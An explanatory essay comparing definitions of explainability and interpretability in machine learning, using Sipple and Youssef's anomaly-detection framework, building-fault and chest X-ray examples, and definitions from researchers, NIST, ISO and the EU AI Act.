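# Explainability and interpretability: the algorithm's explanation and the expert's diagnosis

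## The distinction and the background it needs

Explainability and interpretability are two terms for how people come to understand the output of a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. Most researchers in data mining and machine learning use them as synonyms, and *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2022) explicitly follows that convention. Some authors distinguish the two. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (Sipple and Youssef, 2022), a paper about finding faults in machines, treats explainability as the job of an algorithm, which extracts an explanation from the model, and interpretability as the job of an expert, who combines that explanation with knowledge of the subject to reach a diagnosis.

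### From a score to a diagnosis

Sipple and Youssef start with a technician who maintains thousands of networked devices, some of which are probably faulty at any given moment. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, described one such setting, in which a system monitored more than 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings in the California Bay Area. Each device reported 4 to 20 values, such as room temperature or airflow, every five to ten minutes. Nobody had a full record of past failures from which a computer could learn to recognize each fault, and hand-written rules raised far too many false alarms. Sipple therefore used an anomaly detector, a model that learns the pattern of normal operation and scores each new observation against it, from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal).

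Suppose the technician gets only a score near 0 for one device. The technician then knows that something about the device is unusual, but not which reading is responsible or whether the trip is worth making. Often it isn't. In Sipple's buildings, the facilities team reviewed the anomalies every day and called a technician for only a little over 44% of them. Most of the others came from places with odd climates, such as laboratories and unoccupied zones.

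An attribution divides responsibility for the score among the readings. Sipple and Youssef give an example from a variable air volume device, which heats the air going into an office and controls its flow. At 11:40 one morning, the hot water reaching the device turned cooler, and the device began to look anomalous. At 11:54, the explanation assigned 74% of the responsibility to the heating-water valve and showed that the valve was 100% open, against an expected 50%. With this information, the technician can ignore most of the readings and begin with the heating circuit.

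But the valve was fine. It had opened wide because the water was too cool to warm the air, as a working valve should. To trace the fault from the valve to the water supply, the technician has to know what the valve is for, how the controls react when heating falls short, and what lies upstream. None of this is in the attribution, and a technician who read the attribution as a diagnosis might well replace a sound valve. Rules of thumb are of limited help. Sipple had observed that blame on a single reading usually identifies a broken sensor, while blame on several helps to pinpoint a mechanical failure such as a stuck damper, but here one reading received most of the blame and no sensor had broken.

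### Some vocabulary

A model is a black box when its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a shallow decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions. For the rest, engineers use post-hoc explanation, in which they apply a separate method to the trained model to find out why it gives the results it does. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model computed.

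Explanations can be global or local. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts how patients in critical care will fare. A global method gives the patient's age one importance score for the whole model, whereas a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. The technician needs a local explanation because they are diagnosing one device at one time.

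Three attribution methods come up throughout this literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which varies an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model that imitates the original near that input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the input variables as players in a cooperative game and credits each with the change it makes to the prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could join. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline point to the input and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each variable along the way.

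LIME and the general version of SHAP work on any model, because they need only its inputs and outputs. Integrated Gradients needs the model's gradients and a baseline. For a photograph, the baseline is usually a black image. For a heating unit, Sipple used the nearest normal observation. The "expected 50%" for the valve comes from a baseline of this kind.

### The split in symbols

Sipple and Youssef write the division of labour as a chain of functions. An observation x is a list of D numbers, one for each reading. Then:

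- F, the anomaly detector, maps x to a single score between 0 and 1.
- B, the explanation function, maps x to an attribution b, a list of D shares. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and together they come to no more than 1. If the method uses a baseline point x′, the notation is B(x, x′).
- I, the interpretation function, maps b to a set of diagnostic conditions taken from C, the set of all the conditions known to the expert.

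The values of I lie in the power set of C, the collection of all its subsets, so an interpretation need not single out one fault. Suppose a technician knows three conditions: a failed temperature sensor, a stuck damper and a loss of hot water. I may return any of the eight subsets of these, including a pair of candidates that the technician must still tell apart, or the empty set if the attribution matches none of the three conditions. When Li and colleagues restate the distinction, they have the expert identify "a unique diagnostic condition", which is more than the formula requires. Because I returns only subsets of C, no attribution, however good, will lead this technician to a fault that is missing from C.

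The definition of I is awkward because its only input is the attribution. In their prose, Sipple and Youssef ask the expert to relate the observation, the prediction and the explanation to the context of the system and a body of knowledge. The knowledge could perhaps be part of the function, so that each expert has a different I. But the observed values would have to be inputs, and the diagnosis in the valve case relied heavily on the contrast between 100% and 50%. The notation is best taken as a sketch of who does what, since it leaves out much of what a diagnosis uses.

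"Expert" here means anyone with a stake in the system who applies knowledge to an explanation to reach a goal. The most important type for diagnosis is what Sipple and Youssef call *technicus*, a person who knows the system in detail and acts to change it. They intend the word to include physicians as well as repair technicians.

The split suits anomaly detection particularly well because the detector outputs only "not normal", and the expert still has to make the diagnosis. In a medical example from Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the result. The doctor is checking a diagnosis the model has already made.

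### Sipple and Youssef's comparison

Sipple and Youssef also compare the two terms point by point:

| | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Algorithmic | Cognitive |
| Source | Expressed by the model | Generated and used by the expert |
| Role in communication | Transmitter | Receiver |
| Mapping | Observation to attribution | Attribution to diagnostic condition |
| Relation at issue | Correlation in space and time | Root cause and causation |
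| Result | Expresses symptoms | Diagnoses and treats |

The words "transmitter" and "receiver" come from Claude Shannon's model of communication, in which a message passes from a sender to a recipient over a noisy channel.

The contrast between an algorithmic and a cognitive task matters in practice because a computer can calculate attributions for every device in 145 buildings all day, while technicians have limited time. Sipple and Youssef hypothesise that explaining anomalies will reduce the human work of handling a stream of alarms.

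The most substantial of these contrasts is between correlation and cause, as the valve case shows. By 12:24 the unit had raised its airflow to 1.2 cubic feet per minute, against an expected 0.5, to make up for the cool water. The attribution was now split almost evenly between the valve (43%) and the airflow (41%). The cause was the same as half an hour before, but different readings now departed from normal, and this kind of attribution can only follow those departures. According to *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), even most earlier causal methods for finding root causes identify where an anomaly originates without explaining how it occurs, for instance whether a measurement was wrong or the underlying mechanism had changed.

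The medical comparison to symptoms and diagnosis is apt, but "diagnoses and treats" covers more than the function I, which only outputs a set of conditions. Choosing a repair also depends on things like its cost and the harm of waiting. Sipple and Youssef count that choice as part of interpretability but give no formula for it.

### Why it matters who made the mistake

An expert can reach the wrong diagnosis even when the attribution describes the model accurately. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. An attribution method then correctly gives age some importance, because the model uses it. A physician who concludes from this that age is related to the disease is mistaken.

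They also give a simpler, arithmetic version. Let y be the quantity to predict, let x₂ be unrelated to y, and let x₁ = y − x₂. The best linear model adds the two inputs, because x₁ + x₂ = y, so it gives them equal weight even though x₂ alone carries no information about y. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues cite proofs that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can all assign importance to suppressors. Readings from a heating unit are also heavily interdependent. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that many attribution techniques ignore the dependencies between sensors and over time, which makes them less reliable for tracing root causes.

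The attribution itself can also be wrong. In *Feature salience*, an overlapping group of researchers (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first condition, half of each in the second, and none in the third. The first group of networks clearly learned to rely on the watermark. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) once the watermark no longer went with either animal. A method that reflects what a network has learned should therefore have given the watermark far more importance in this group than in the others.

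Training made little difference to how much importance five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP, gave to the watermark area. The training condition accounted for at most 3% of the variation in that importance, while whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45%. The maps resembled the output of a plain edge-detection filter, which uses no model. Some of the highlighting may still be accurate, because networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse when most of the dog images had one, so the mark must have affected their output. It is much harder to see how nearly equal highlighting in all three training conditions could be accurate.

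The two failures need different repairs. If the attribution misrepresents the model, the engineer should change the method or the baseline and test the result on cases with a known answer. If the attribution is accurate but the diagnosis is wrong, a more faithful method will not correct it. The expert needs to know how the inputs relate to one another and to the condition, or needs another sensor. Sipple and Youssef remark that too few independent readings make a diagnosis ambiguous.

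A strange attribution may accurately reflect a strange model, so it is hard to tell errors of the attribution method from errors of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up the two, along with side effects of altering the data.

### Where the distinction came from

The distinction comes most directly from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), an April 2021 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Broniatowski drew on experimental psychology to argue that an explanation describes how an output came about, while an interpretation is what the output means to a person with a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that its software detected an irregular fuel flow. The interpretation,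 for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

Broniatowski placed both explanation and interpretation in the user's mind, as two mental representations that form side by side. Sipple and Youssef kept the distinction but assigned explanation to the algorithm. Their paper, *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, appeared in 2022 in the proceedings of ISMIS, a symposium on intelligent systems, in Springer's Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence. Its usage was new even for Sipple, whose 2020 paper had described calculating attributions as "interpreting" anomalies.

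## How researchers and standards define the two words

Many other researchers have tried to settle what the two words mean, and they disagree. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 terms that the literature often uses interchangeably, including "intelligibility", "transparency" and "sensemaking". They also point to circular definitions, on which a thing is explainable if people can interpret it. Dictionaries are not much help. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, looked up both words in six reference works, and five of the six defined interpretation in terms of explaining. (XAI is the usual abbreviation for explainable AI.)

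The definitions become easier to compare if one asks of each where the human comes in. Suppose a neural network examines a chest X-ray and reports pneumonia with a score of 0.9. A separate program then produces a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture to show which pixels mattered most to the network, and the lower part of the right lung is red. A radiologist looks at the X-ray, the score and the heatmap. What the heatmap counts as depends on whose vocabulary one adopts:

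| Use of the words | Where the human comes in | What the heatmap is |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation is what the reader does with an explanation | After the program has produced the heatmap | An explanation that still needs interpreting |
| Explanation and interpretation both form in the user's mind | As soon as the user sees any output | Material from which the user may form either |
| Interpretability is a property of the model | As a judge of the model itself | An explanation of a model that is not interpretable |
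| Interpretation turns one explanation into a clearer one | As the person who should find it clearer | Already an interpretation |
| The words are synonyms | As the person who understands the decision | An explanation or an interpretation, with no difference |
| Explainability is the process that yields understanding | As someone with background knowledge | An insight into the model, not yet explainability |
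| Interpretation is the study of a model's internals | As a developer or scientist | An attempt at explanation, meant for users |

### Interpretation as something the reader does

Palacio and colleagues define an explanation as the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand them, and interpretation as the assignment of meaning to an explanation. The facts have to be beyond dispute, so Palacio and colleagues take them from the mathematics of the model, such as the value of a parameter or a gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if one pixel changed slightly. In the X-ray case, the explanation is the process of calculating the gradients and painting them over the picture. Interpretation happens when someone decides how to read the resulting numbers and colours.

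Part of that reading is convention, such as whether red or white stands for high values. Another part is a claim about the task. In an example from Palacio and colleagues, high values on a chicken's beak indicate that the network has detected the beak and connects it with the class "chicken". For the X-ray, the matching claim would be that the network has found something in the lower right lung and connects it with pneumonia.

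An engineer could write down both parts before any radiologist sees the picture. Palacio and colleagues make the people who propose a method responsible for stating the context in which others can interpret its output. They think that fitting the interpretation to how a particular user thinks speeds up understanding but doesn't change the interpretation itself. So the human in this definition may be the engineer who writes the two parts down as much as the radiologist who reads them.

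This kind of interpretation is also not a diagnosis, because it describes only the network. A radiologist who understands that the network relied on the lower right lung still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia, fluid or a collapsed section of lung. That decision is what Sipple and Youssef mean by interpretation. They also expect the expert to find a root cause, whereas Palacio and colleagues treat causation as optional and argue that LIME and SHAP cannot support causal readings.

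Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, surveyed 58 papers on the field's problems and found no agreement about the terms. They propose that explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, while interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the domain. The same heatmap might therefore be highly interpretable to a radiologist but barely interpretable to the patient.

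Saeed and Omlin spell out "making sense" with several questions, including whether the explanation is consistent with the audience's knowledge. This criterion is risky. Suppose the network has learned to associate one hospital's label with pneumonia, so the heatmap is red over the label in the corner of the X-ray. The heatmap would score badly because it conflicts with what a radiologist knows about lungs, yet it would be very valuable because it shows the radiologist that the network is relying on the label. Saeed and Omlin call their distinction "not ideal" and offer it as a first step.

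### In parallel or in series

Palacio and colleagues, Saeed and Omlin, and Sipple and Youssef all put the explanation before the interpretation. Broniatowski says the user forms the two in parallel. The interpretation draws on background knowledge and values, while the explanation requires technical expertise. The user then makes a decision based on some combination of the two.

A medical example shows how independent the two can be. A statistical model estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's respiratory infection is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. An explanation lists the model's coefficients and the patient's values for sore throat, fever, cough and so on, and shows how they are multiplied and added to produce the probability. "This is where the explanation would stop", Broniatowski writes. An interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help this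 patient, and could cause unpleasant side effects and harm other people by promoting resistance.

A physician could form that interpretation without the coefficients, using only the probability, some medical knowledge and a view about what matters. Sipple and Youssef's interpretation function takes an attribution as its input, so under their formula a radiologist with no heatmap has nothing to interpret. Under Broniatowski's account, the same radiologist can interpret the score of 0.9 by itself, perhaps as "someone should look at this patient today".

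The difference affects what to build. If interpretation depends on an attribution, a better attribution method is an obvious way to help the expert. If the two form in parallel, a detailed explanation may add nothing for someone who already has what the decision requires, so Broniatowski recommends that interpretable systems give no more detail than a consequential decision needs. Anomaly detection is the more favourable case for Sipple and Youssef because the technician has more need of the attribution: "something is unusual about this device" gives a technician much less information than "this infection is probably not bacterial" gives a physician.

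In Broniatowski's account, a machine can contribute to interpretation. In the antibiotic example, the system states the three reasons against prescribing. The interpretation forms in the physician's mind, but the software can supply the wording if its designers know what the physician is trying to decide. An expert may also depart from the stated reasons, for instance because the patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection.

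### Interpretation before the explanation

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines the two words using terms from knowledge management research, and includes the choice of what to show the reader in the definition. Interpretation is "sense-reading", or making sense of information one receives, and explanation is "sense-giving", or assigning meaning to information one conveys to others. In this account, an analyst interprets evidence from the data, the model and its output, then selects some of it to present as an explanation. The recipient then interprets that explanation through a different set of assumptions.

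In the X-ray example, Zhong's scheme includes the engineer, whom the other definitions leave out. Before the radiologist sees anything, the engineer has chosen a method, perhaps looked at several heatmaps, set the threshold above which a pixel turns red, and decided to show the evidence for pneumonia but not the evidence against it. The engineer may mean "these pixels raised the score", and the radiologist may read "the disease is here". Because Zhong's scheme includes the engineer, it can describe this mismatch, which a chain that begins with the algorithm leaves out.

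The rest of Zhong's framework records who or what contributed each claim. For each claim, it also records the source, the operation that produced it, and its scope, assumptions and limitations. The framework sorts the steps of any explanation method into five roles: extracting information from the data, extracting it from the model's internals, extracting it from the model's outputs, running an additional analysis after training, and assembling an account for the audience. LIME, for example, uses nothing from the model's internals. Its sampling and fitting count as the additional analysis, and its account for the audience is a list of important features.

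Zhong gives three of the modules names that begin with "Interpret", but warns that running one is not the same as a person's cognitive interpretation. The module extracts candidate evidence, and whether that evidence means anything to anyone is a separate, empirical question. Zhong also says that fitting a method into the framework does not make its explanations correct, faithful or useful. The mappings are Zhong's own, and nobody has yet shown that independent analysts would classify a given method the same way.

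Sipple and Youssef's version can accommodate much of this. They call explainability "principally" an algorithmic task and interpretability "principally" a cognitive one, which allows for some human work on the algorithm's side. Their own method includes plenty of it, since they choose which normal observations may serve as baselines and how to measure distance, and they justify both choices with research on how people sort objects into categories. But their division cannot easily describe these choices as interpretations, which they are, and which an engineer can get wrong.

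### Interpretability as a property of the model

Many researchers use "interpretable" to describe a model, not what a reader does with an explanation. The best-known advocate of this usage is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. According to her definitions, as quoted by Broniatowski, an interpretable model has a form that its designers have constrained to be useful to someone or to obey what people know about the domain. For instance, a designer might require that the predicted risk never fall as a patient's fever rises. An explainable model is a black box with a second model created to explain it.

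Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, builds on Rudin's work and makes the role of the human explicit. A model is interpretable to the degree that a given person can understand its decision process from the model alone. Explainability refers to the methods for creating explanations, which present information that is not apparent from the model itself. A model with few parameters and inputs is usually easier to understand, but Leblanc regards the final judgment of interpretability as an opinion, so two people may disagree about the same model without either being wrong.

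Under this definition, no heatmap can make the X-ray network interpretable. The heatmap is separate from the network, and nobody can follow the network's decision process by inspecting its millions of parameters. A short checklist that adds one point each for fever, cough and rapid breathing would be interpretable to any doctor, but it could not be used to read an X-ray.

Sokol and Flach summarise a related account by Zachary Lipton, who distinguishes three ways people can understand how a model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole of it. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense separately. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure that fitted it to the data. A model can have one of these properties without another. For example, a decision tree with ten thousand branches may be decomposable, since each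 branch tests a simple condition, but nobody could simulate it. Lipton calls all three properties transparency, which covers much of what Rudin and Leblanc call interpretability. This overlap is another reason to check an author's definitions before comparing conclusions.

Part of Rudin's case against explaining black boxes, which Leblanc repeats, is that every such explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would be the same as the model, and the model would be unnecessary. This argument shows only that an explanation must leave things out, not that what remains is false. For example, a statement that the network's score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when someone blanks out the lower right lung can be accurate even though it omits nearly everything about the network.

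Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, similarly argues that an explanation, like a map, must contain less than what it represents to be useful. He illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers draw a map of an empire at a scale of one to one, and later generations find it useless.

But Demichelis, unusually, reserves "explainability" for an account that is complete and unambiguous, as a mathematical proof is, and uses "interpretability" where no such account is possible. In this sense LIME, SHAP and the X-ray heatmap provide interpretations, because they can be read in more than one way. Demichelis compares this ambiguity to a problem posed by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit, and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its posture.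 Similarly, when the heatmap shows a red patch on a lung, the network may have responded to a cloudy area, to the edge of that area, or to the outline of the diaphragm beneath it.

A weaker objection to heatmaps is that they may correctly show which parts of an image a model used but not how it used them. This objection does not depend on claims about perfect faithfulness. Leblanc takes it from Rudin and her colleagues, who imagine two estate agents pricing a house. One names a price and gives no reason. The other says that the price comes from the roof and the backyard, but not how. A saliency map is like the second agent's answer because it can leave out how the features led to the result, which is what a buyer or a radiologist most wants to know.

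Unlike Rudin, Leblanc sees a use for explanation, because even an interpretable model leaves out useful information. For example, the four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet produce nearly identical regression lines, but plotting them shows that they have quite different shapes. Someone who studied only the regression line would never discover this, even though the line is as readable as a model can be. A readable model also does not show which training examples influenced it most, or how much an input would have to change to alter the result. Leblanc therefore recommends applying explanation methods to interpretable models, where a user can check the explanation against the model itself.

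### Interpretation as making an explanation clearer

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, draw on the philosophy of science to argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complicated they are. Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers built it with 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, and when a hospital used it, its grades agreed with the experts' 90% of the time. The network has 18 layers, and no one can follow all of its arithmetic.

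In one classic account, explaining something means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. Erasmus and colleagues construct such a deduction for a network's classification of a single mammogram. The classification follows from premises that list every weight in the network, every connection between its units, the numerical values of the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. This is an explanation in the full philosophical sense, but it is practically unreadable.

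Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's results do not become less explainable as the network grows. Suppose a result x follows from a law L and some evidence E. If we replace L with many more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, which jointly entail L, the deduction is longer, but x still follows and is no less explained. They argue the same for explanations that use statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms. For example, additional statistical facts may make an outcome more or less probable, but the inference is still of the same kind.

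Understanding, unlike explainability, depends on the person as well as the explanation. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, and both will lose track if it is long enough. Complexity therefore reduces understanding but not explainability. If this is right, the familiar trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability, where it exists, is actually between accuracy and how well people understand the model.

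Interpretation is their remedy. It is something one does to an explanation to obtain another explanation that is easier to understand, and they describe several ways of doing it:

- Restriction to fewer cases. A network that has learned the absolute value function, |x|, is easier to explain if one cares only about positive inputs, because there the function is simply x.
- Approximation. One replaces a complicated function f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to it, for instance in the sense that the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))², added up over the inputs, is small.
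- Substitution of familiar terms. An explanation that mentions a variable v becomes clearer once somebody finds out that v stands for tissue that appears white on the image, and rewrites the explanation accordingly.

LIME combines restriction and approximation, since it fits a simple model near a single input. Erasmus and colleagues count heatmaps as interpretations on the same grounds. Palacio and colleagues and Sipple and Youssef would call the radiologist's heatmap an explanation that needs interpreting, but for Erasmus and colleagues it is already the finished interpretation of a much longer explanation that nobody has read. A program can produce this interpretation without an expert's help, but it succeeds only if somebody finds it more understandable than the longer explanation.

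Philosophers who hold that an explanation must suit its audience will reject the first step. They would say that a list of several million weights is not an explanation, because it explains nothing to a doctor. Erasmus and colleagues reply that one can consider the audience when choosing among explanations without making the audience part of the definition of an explanation. They admit that their view counts many bad explanations as explanations. The reply is coherent but settles less than it seems to, because a hospital that asks for an explainable system wants something its doctors can understand, and access to the weights would not meet that need. The difficulty remains, and the argument is mainly useful for showing that it lies in matching the explanation to the reader.

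It also doesn't explain the shadow on the lung, which is the radiologist's task. The deduction and the heatmap both explain only why the network reported pneumonia. Using the heatmap to understand the patient's condition changes what is being explained, and Erasmus and colleagues hold that explaining one thing can help someone understand another only if the two are related in a special way. The network's report and the patient's condition may be related in this way if the network is accurate for reasons that have to do with the disease, but a heatmap cannot guarantee that.

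### One meaning for both words

These definitions all distinguish between the two words, but other researchers treat them as synonyms. According to Erasmus and colleagues, Tim Miller, whose 2019 review brought social science research into the field, accepts that interpretability and explainability are the same thing. Miller adopted a definition from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Sokol and Flach report this as a definition of explainability, while Palacio and colleagues list the identical wording under interpretation in their table.

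The sentence works equally well under either heading, which is good evidence that many researchers have had one idea in mind. The idea is sensible. A radiologist who wants to know why the network reported pneumonia needs to understand the reason, and it makes little difference which word we use for that. But using both words for this idea leaves none for the radiologist's next task, working out what is wrong with the patient.

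Sokol and Flach also want a single central concept, but they give it more structure. Their formula in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* is:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

A brace under the right-hand side of the formula labels it "understanding". The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, but the formula is a summary in words and isn't used to calculate anything. *Defining Explainability*, a set of lecture slides by Sokol, explains the terms. Transparency is insight, of any complexity, into how a system operates. Background knowledge includes the setting in which people use the system and the audience's expertise. Reasoning is the processing of information, "algorithmic or mental".

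In this scheme, the heatmap is only a transparent insight. Explainability comes about when someone who knows about lungs and heatmaps reasons from it to an understanding of the prediction. Sokol and Flach thus use "explainability" for the human work that Sipple and Youssef assign to interpretability, and they list "interpretability" among the properties a system may have.

They also allow either a person or an algorithm to do the reasoning, and their example fits poorly with any definition that separates the two words by who does it. A person can reason about a small decision tree unaided. When the tree grows too large for that, an algorithm has to do the reasoning, for example by searching the tree for a similar case with a different prediction and reporting the contrast. The question and the kind of model stay the same, and only the size of the tree changes whether a person or a program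 does the reasoning. This suggests that "algorithmic" and "cognitive" describe how people divide up a task at a given time better than they describe two kinds of task.

The case is less awkward because the reasoning in both versions of the tree example ends with an understanding of the prediction and does not reach a fault or a disease. Sipple and Youssef could concede that a program may take over any amount of reasoning about the model and still maintain that the diagnosis needs knowledge from outside the model. Whether a program can also supply that knowledge is a separate question.

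### The meanings reversed

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an "explanation attempt" from an "interpretation attempt". An explanation attempt is meant to make a model's decisions understandable to end users so that they will trust it, often by using a second, approximate model. An interpretation attempt is meant to show developers and scientists how the model actually works internally.

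Afroogh and colleagues use the two words in nearly the opposite way from Broniatowski. For Broniatowski, an explanation is a detailed account of the mechanism, suited to technical specialists, while an interpretation tells other users what the output means. Afroogh and colleagues call the specialists' account of the mechanism an interpretation. In their vocabulary, the X-ray heatmap is an attempt at explanation. To interpret the network, researchers would have to identify which of its internal units respond to cloudy areas of lung and trace how those units combine to produce the score.

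This kind of research is usually called mechanistic interpretability, which is probably how most people now encounter the word "interpretability". Even here the terms are used inconsistently. The glossary by Afroogh and colleagues defines mechanistic interpretability as an "explanation attempt" centred on the model, but a few rows earlier it assigns the study of a model's inner workings to interpretation.

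Their definition of explainable AI has a more serious problem. They reason that if a second model were clearly the same as the first in its mechanisms and variables, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. The definition therefore limits explainable AI to second models that are unfaithful or whose faithfulness is unknown, which makes one of the paper's main complaints about explanations almost automatically true. Experiments such as the one with watermarked pictures of cats and dogs are much better evidence, because the attribution methods could have passed them.

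### Standards and law

NIST, which published Broniatowski's report, later used a very similar distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations. NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying an AI system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of its designed purpose. The framework associates explainability with how a system made a decision, and interpretability with why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

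The reference to purpose matters because the same output can mean different things depending on what the system is for. If a hospital bought the X-ray network to decide which pictures a radiologist should read first, a score of 0.9 means "read this one soon". If the hospital bought it to confirm diagnoses, the same score means something like "probably pneumonia". The network, the score and the heatmap are identical in both cases, so studying the mechanism would not reveal which meaning applies.

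The institute has not always distinguished the two words in the same way. Its four principles, as listed by the news site Forkast, require that a system give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience can understand those reasons, that the reasons correctly reflect the system's actual process, and that the system recognise cases for which its designers did not intend it. The second principle concerns the reader and the third concerns the model, but both are principles of explanation. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) similarly combines the two, treating explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand.

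The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "interpret" for something people do with a system's output. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations and people who use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

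This fits the definitions that treat interpretation as something the reader does. The Act does not specify how far that interpretation extends. A radiologist may correctly interpret what a score means about the network and still misjudge the patient. The Act also does not prescribe heatmaps or any other single form of explanation. As Zhong observes, its transparency and oversight requirements depend on the context in which people use the system.

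American credit law, by contrast, emphasizes accuracy. A regulation that Broniatowski quotes requires a lender that turns down an applicant to disclose the principal reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that gives a clear and sensible but false reason has broken this rule, even if the applicant understood it. Under the European rule, a hospital has a problem if its staff cannot understand a printout, even an accurate one.

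### Whether the dispute is only about words

The disagreement over definitions may be only about words. Two researchers could agree on everything that happened between the network, the heatmap and the radiologist, and differ only about which part to call interpretation. They could then translate each other's papers. The definitions matter if they lead researchers to run different tests and count different results as success.

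The disagreement between some of these positions is mostly verbal. Miller's followers and Sokol and Flach use the two words differently, but both would want to know whether the radiologist understands why the network reported pneumonia. Sokol and Flach suggest checking this by questioning people, as a teacher examines a class. Saeed and Omlin's test would look similar, except that they prefer explanations that agree with what the audience already knows.

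Leblanc's definition requires a different test, in which the radiologist would have to understand the network without the heatmap, so improving the heatmap could never improve the result. Sokol's slides include another definition of interpretability, the degree to which a human can consistently predict what a model will do, which also gives a clear test. Testing Erasmus and colleagues' account would require comparing two explanations to see which one the same person understands better. Broniatowski's account would require a group of radiologists who receive the score without the heatmap, because they may interpret the score perfectly well on its own.

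Palacio and colleagues made the distinction that has most influenced how researchers evaluate explanations. They argue that automatic tests suit explanations, because these consist of data and mathematics, while interpretations need tests with people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) adopted these terms in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of automatic tests that sorts the contents of 362 publications into 41 groups of similar measures. They insist on keeping the two kinds of test separate, since an explanation that people find plausible may not be faithful.

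They illustrate the danger with heatmaps. The network and the explanation method can each work or fail, which gives four combinations. Someone who judges by whether the heatmap looks sensible will reach the right conclusion in only one of them, when both work. If the heatmap looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the problem lies in the network or the method. If both have failed, the heatmap may even look sensible by accident. A survey in which radiologists rate heatmaps would therefore provide little evidence of whether the heatmaps describe the network. Dembinsky and colleagues recognise that calling the result "explainability" would hide the difference between looking sensible and describing the network.

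The definitions differ most on whether interpretation ends with understanding the model or with a conclusion about the patient. Suppose the heatmap correctly shows that the network relied on the lower right lung, and the radiologist reads it correctly. The radiologist follows the network and diagnoses pneumonia, but the patient has a collapsed section of lung. Palacio and colleagues could count both the explanation and the interpretation as successes, since the explanation is faithful and the radiologist understood it, but for Sipple and Youssef the interpretation has failed because the diagnosis is wrong.

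A false explanation can also lead to a correct diagnosis. For example, a network may rely on the hospital's label in the corner of the image, while a poor explanation method produces a heatmap that marks the lung in red. The radiologist looks there, notices a real shadow and correctly diagnoses pneumonia. A researcher who measured only diagnoses would recommend this heatmap, and would not expect the network to fail when the hospital changed its labels.

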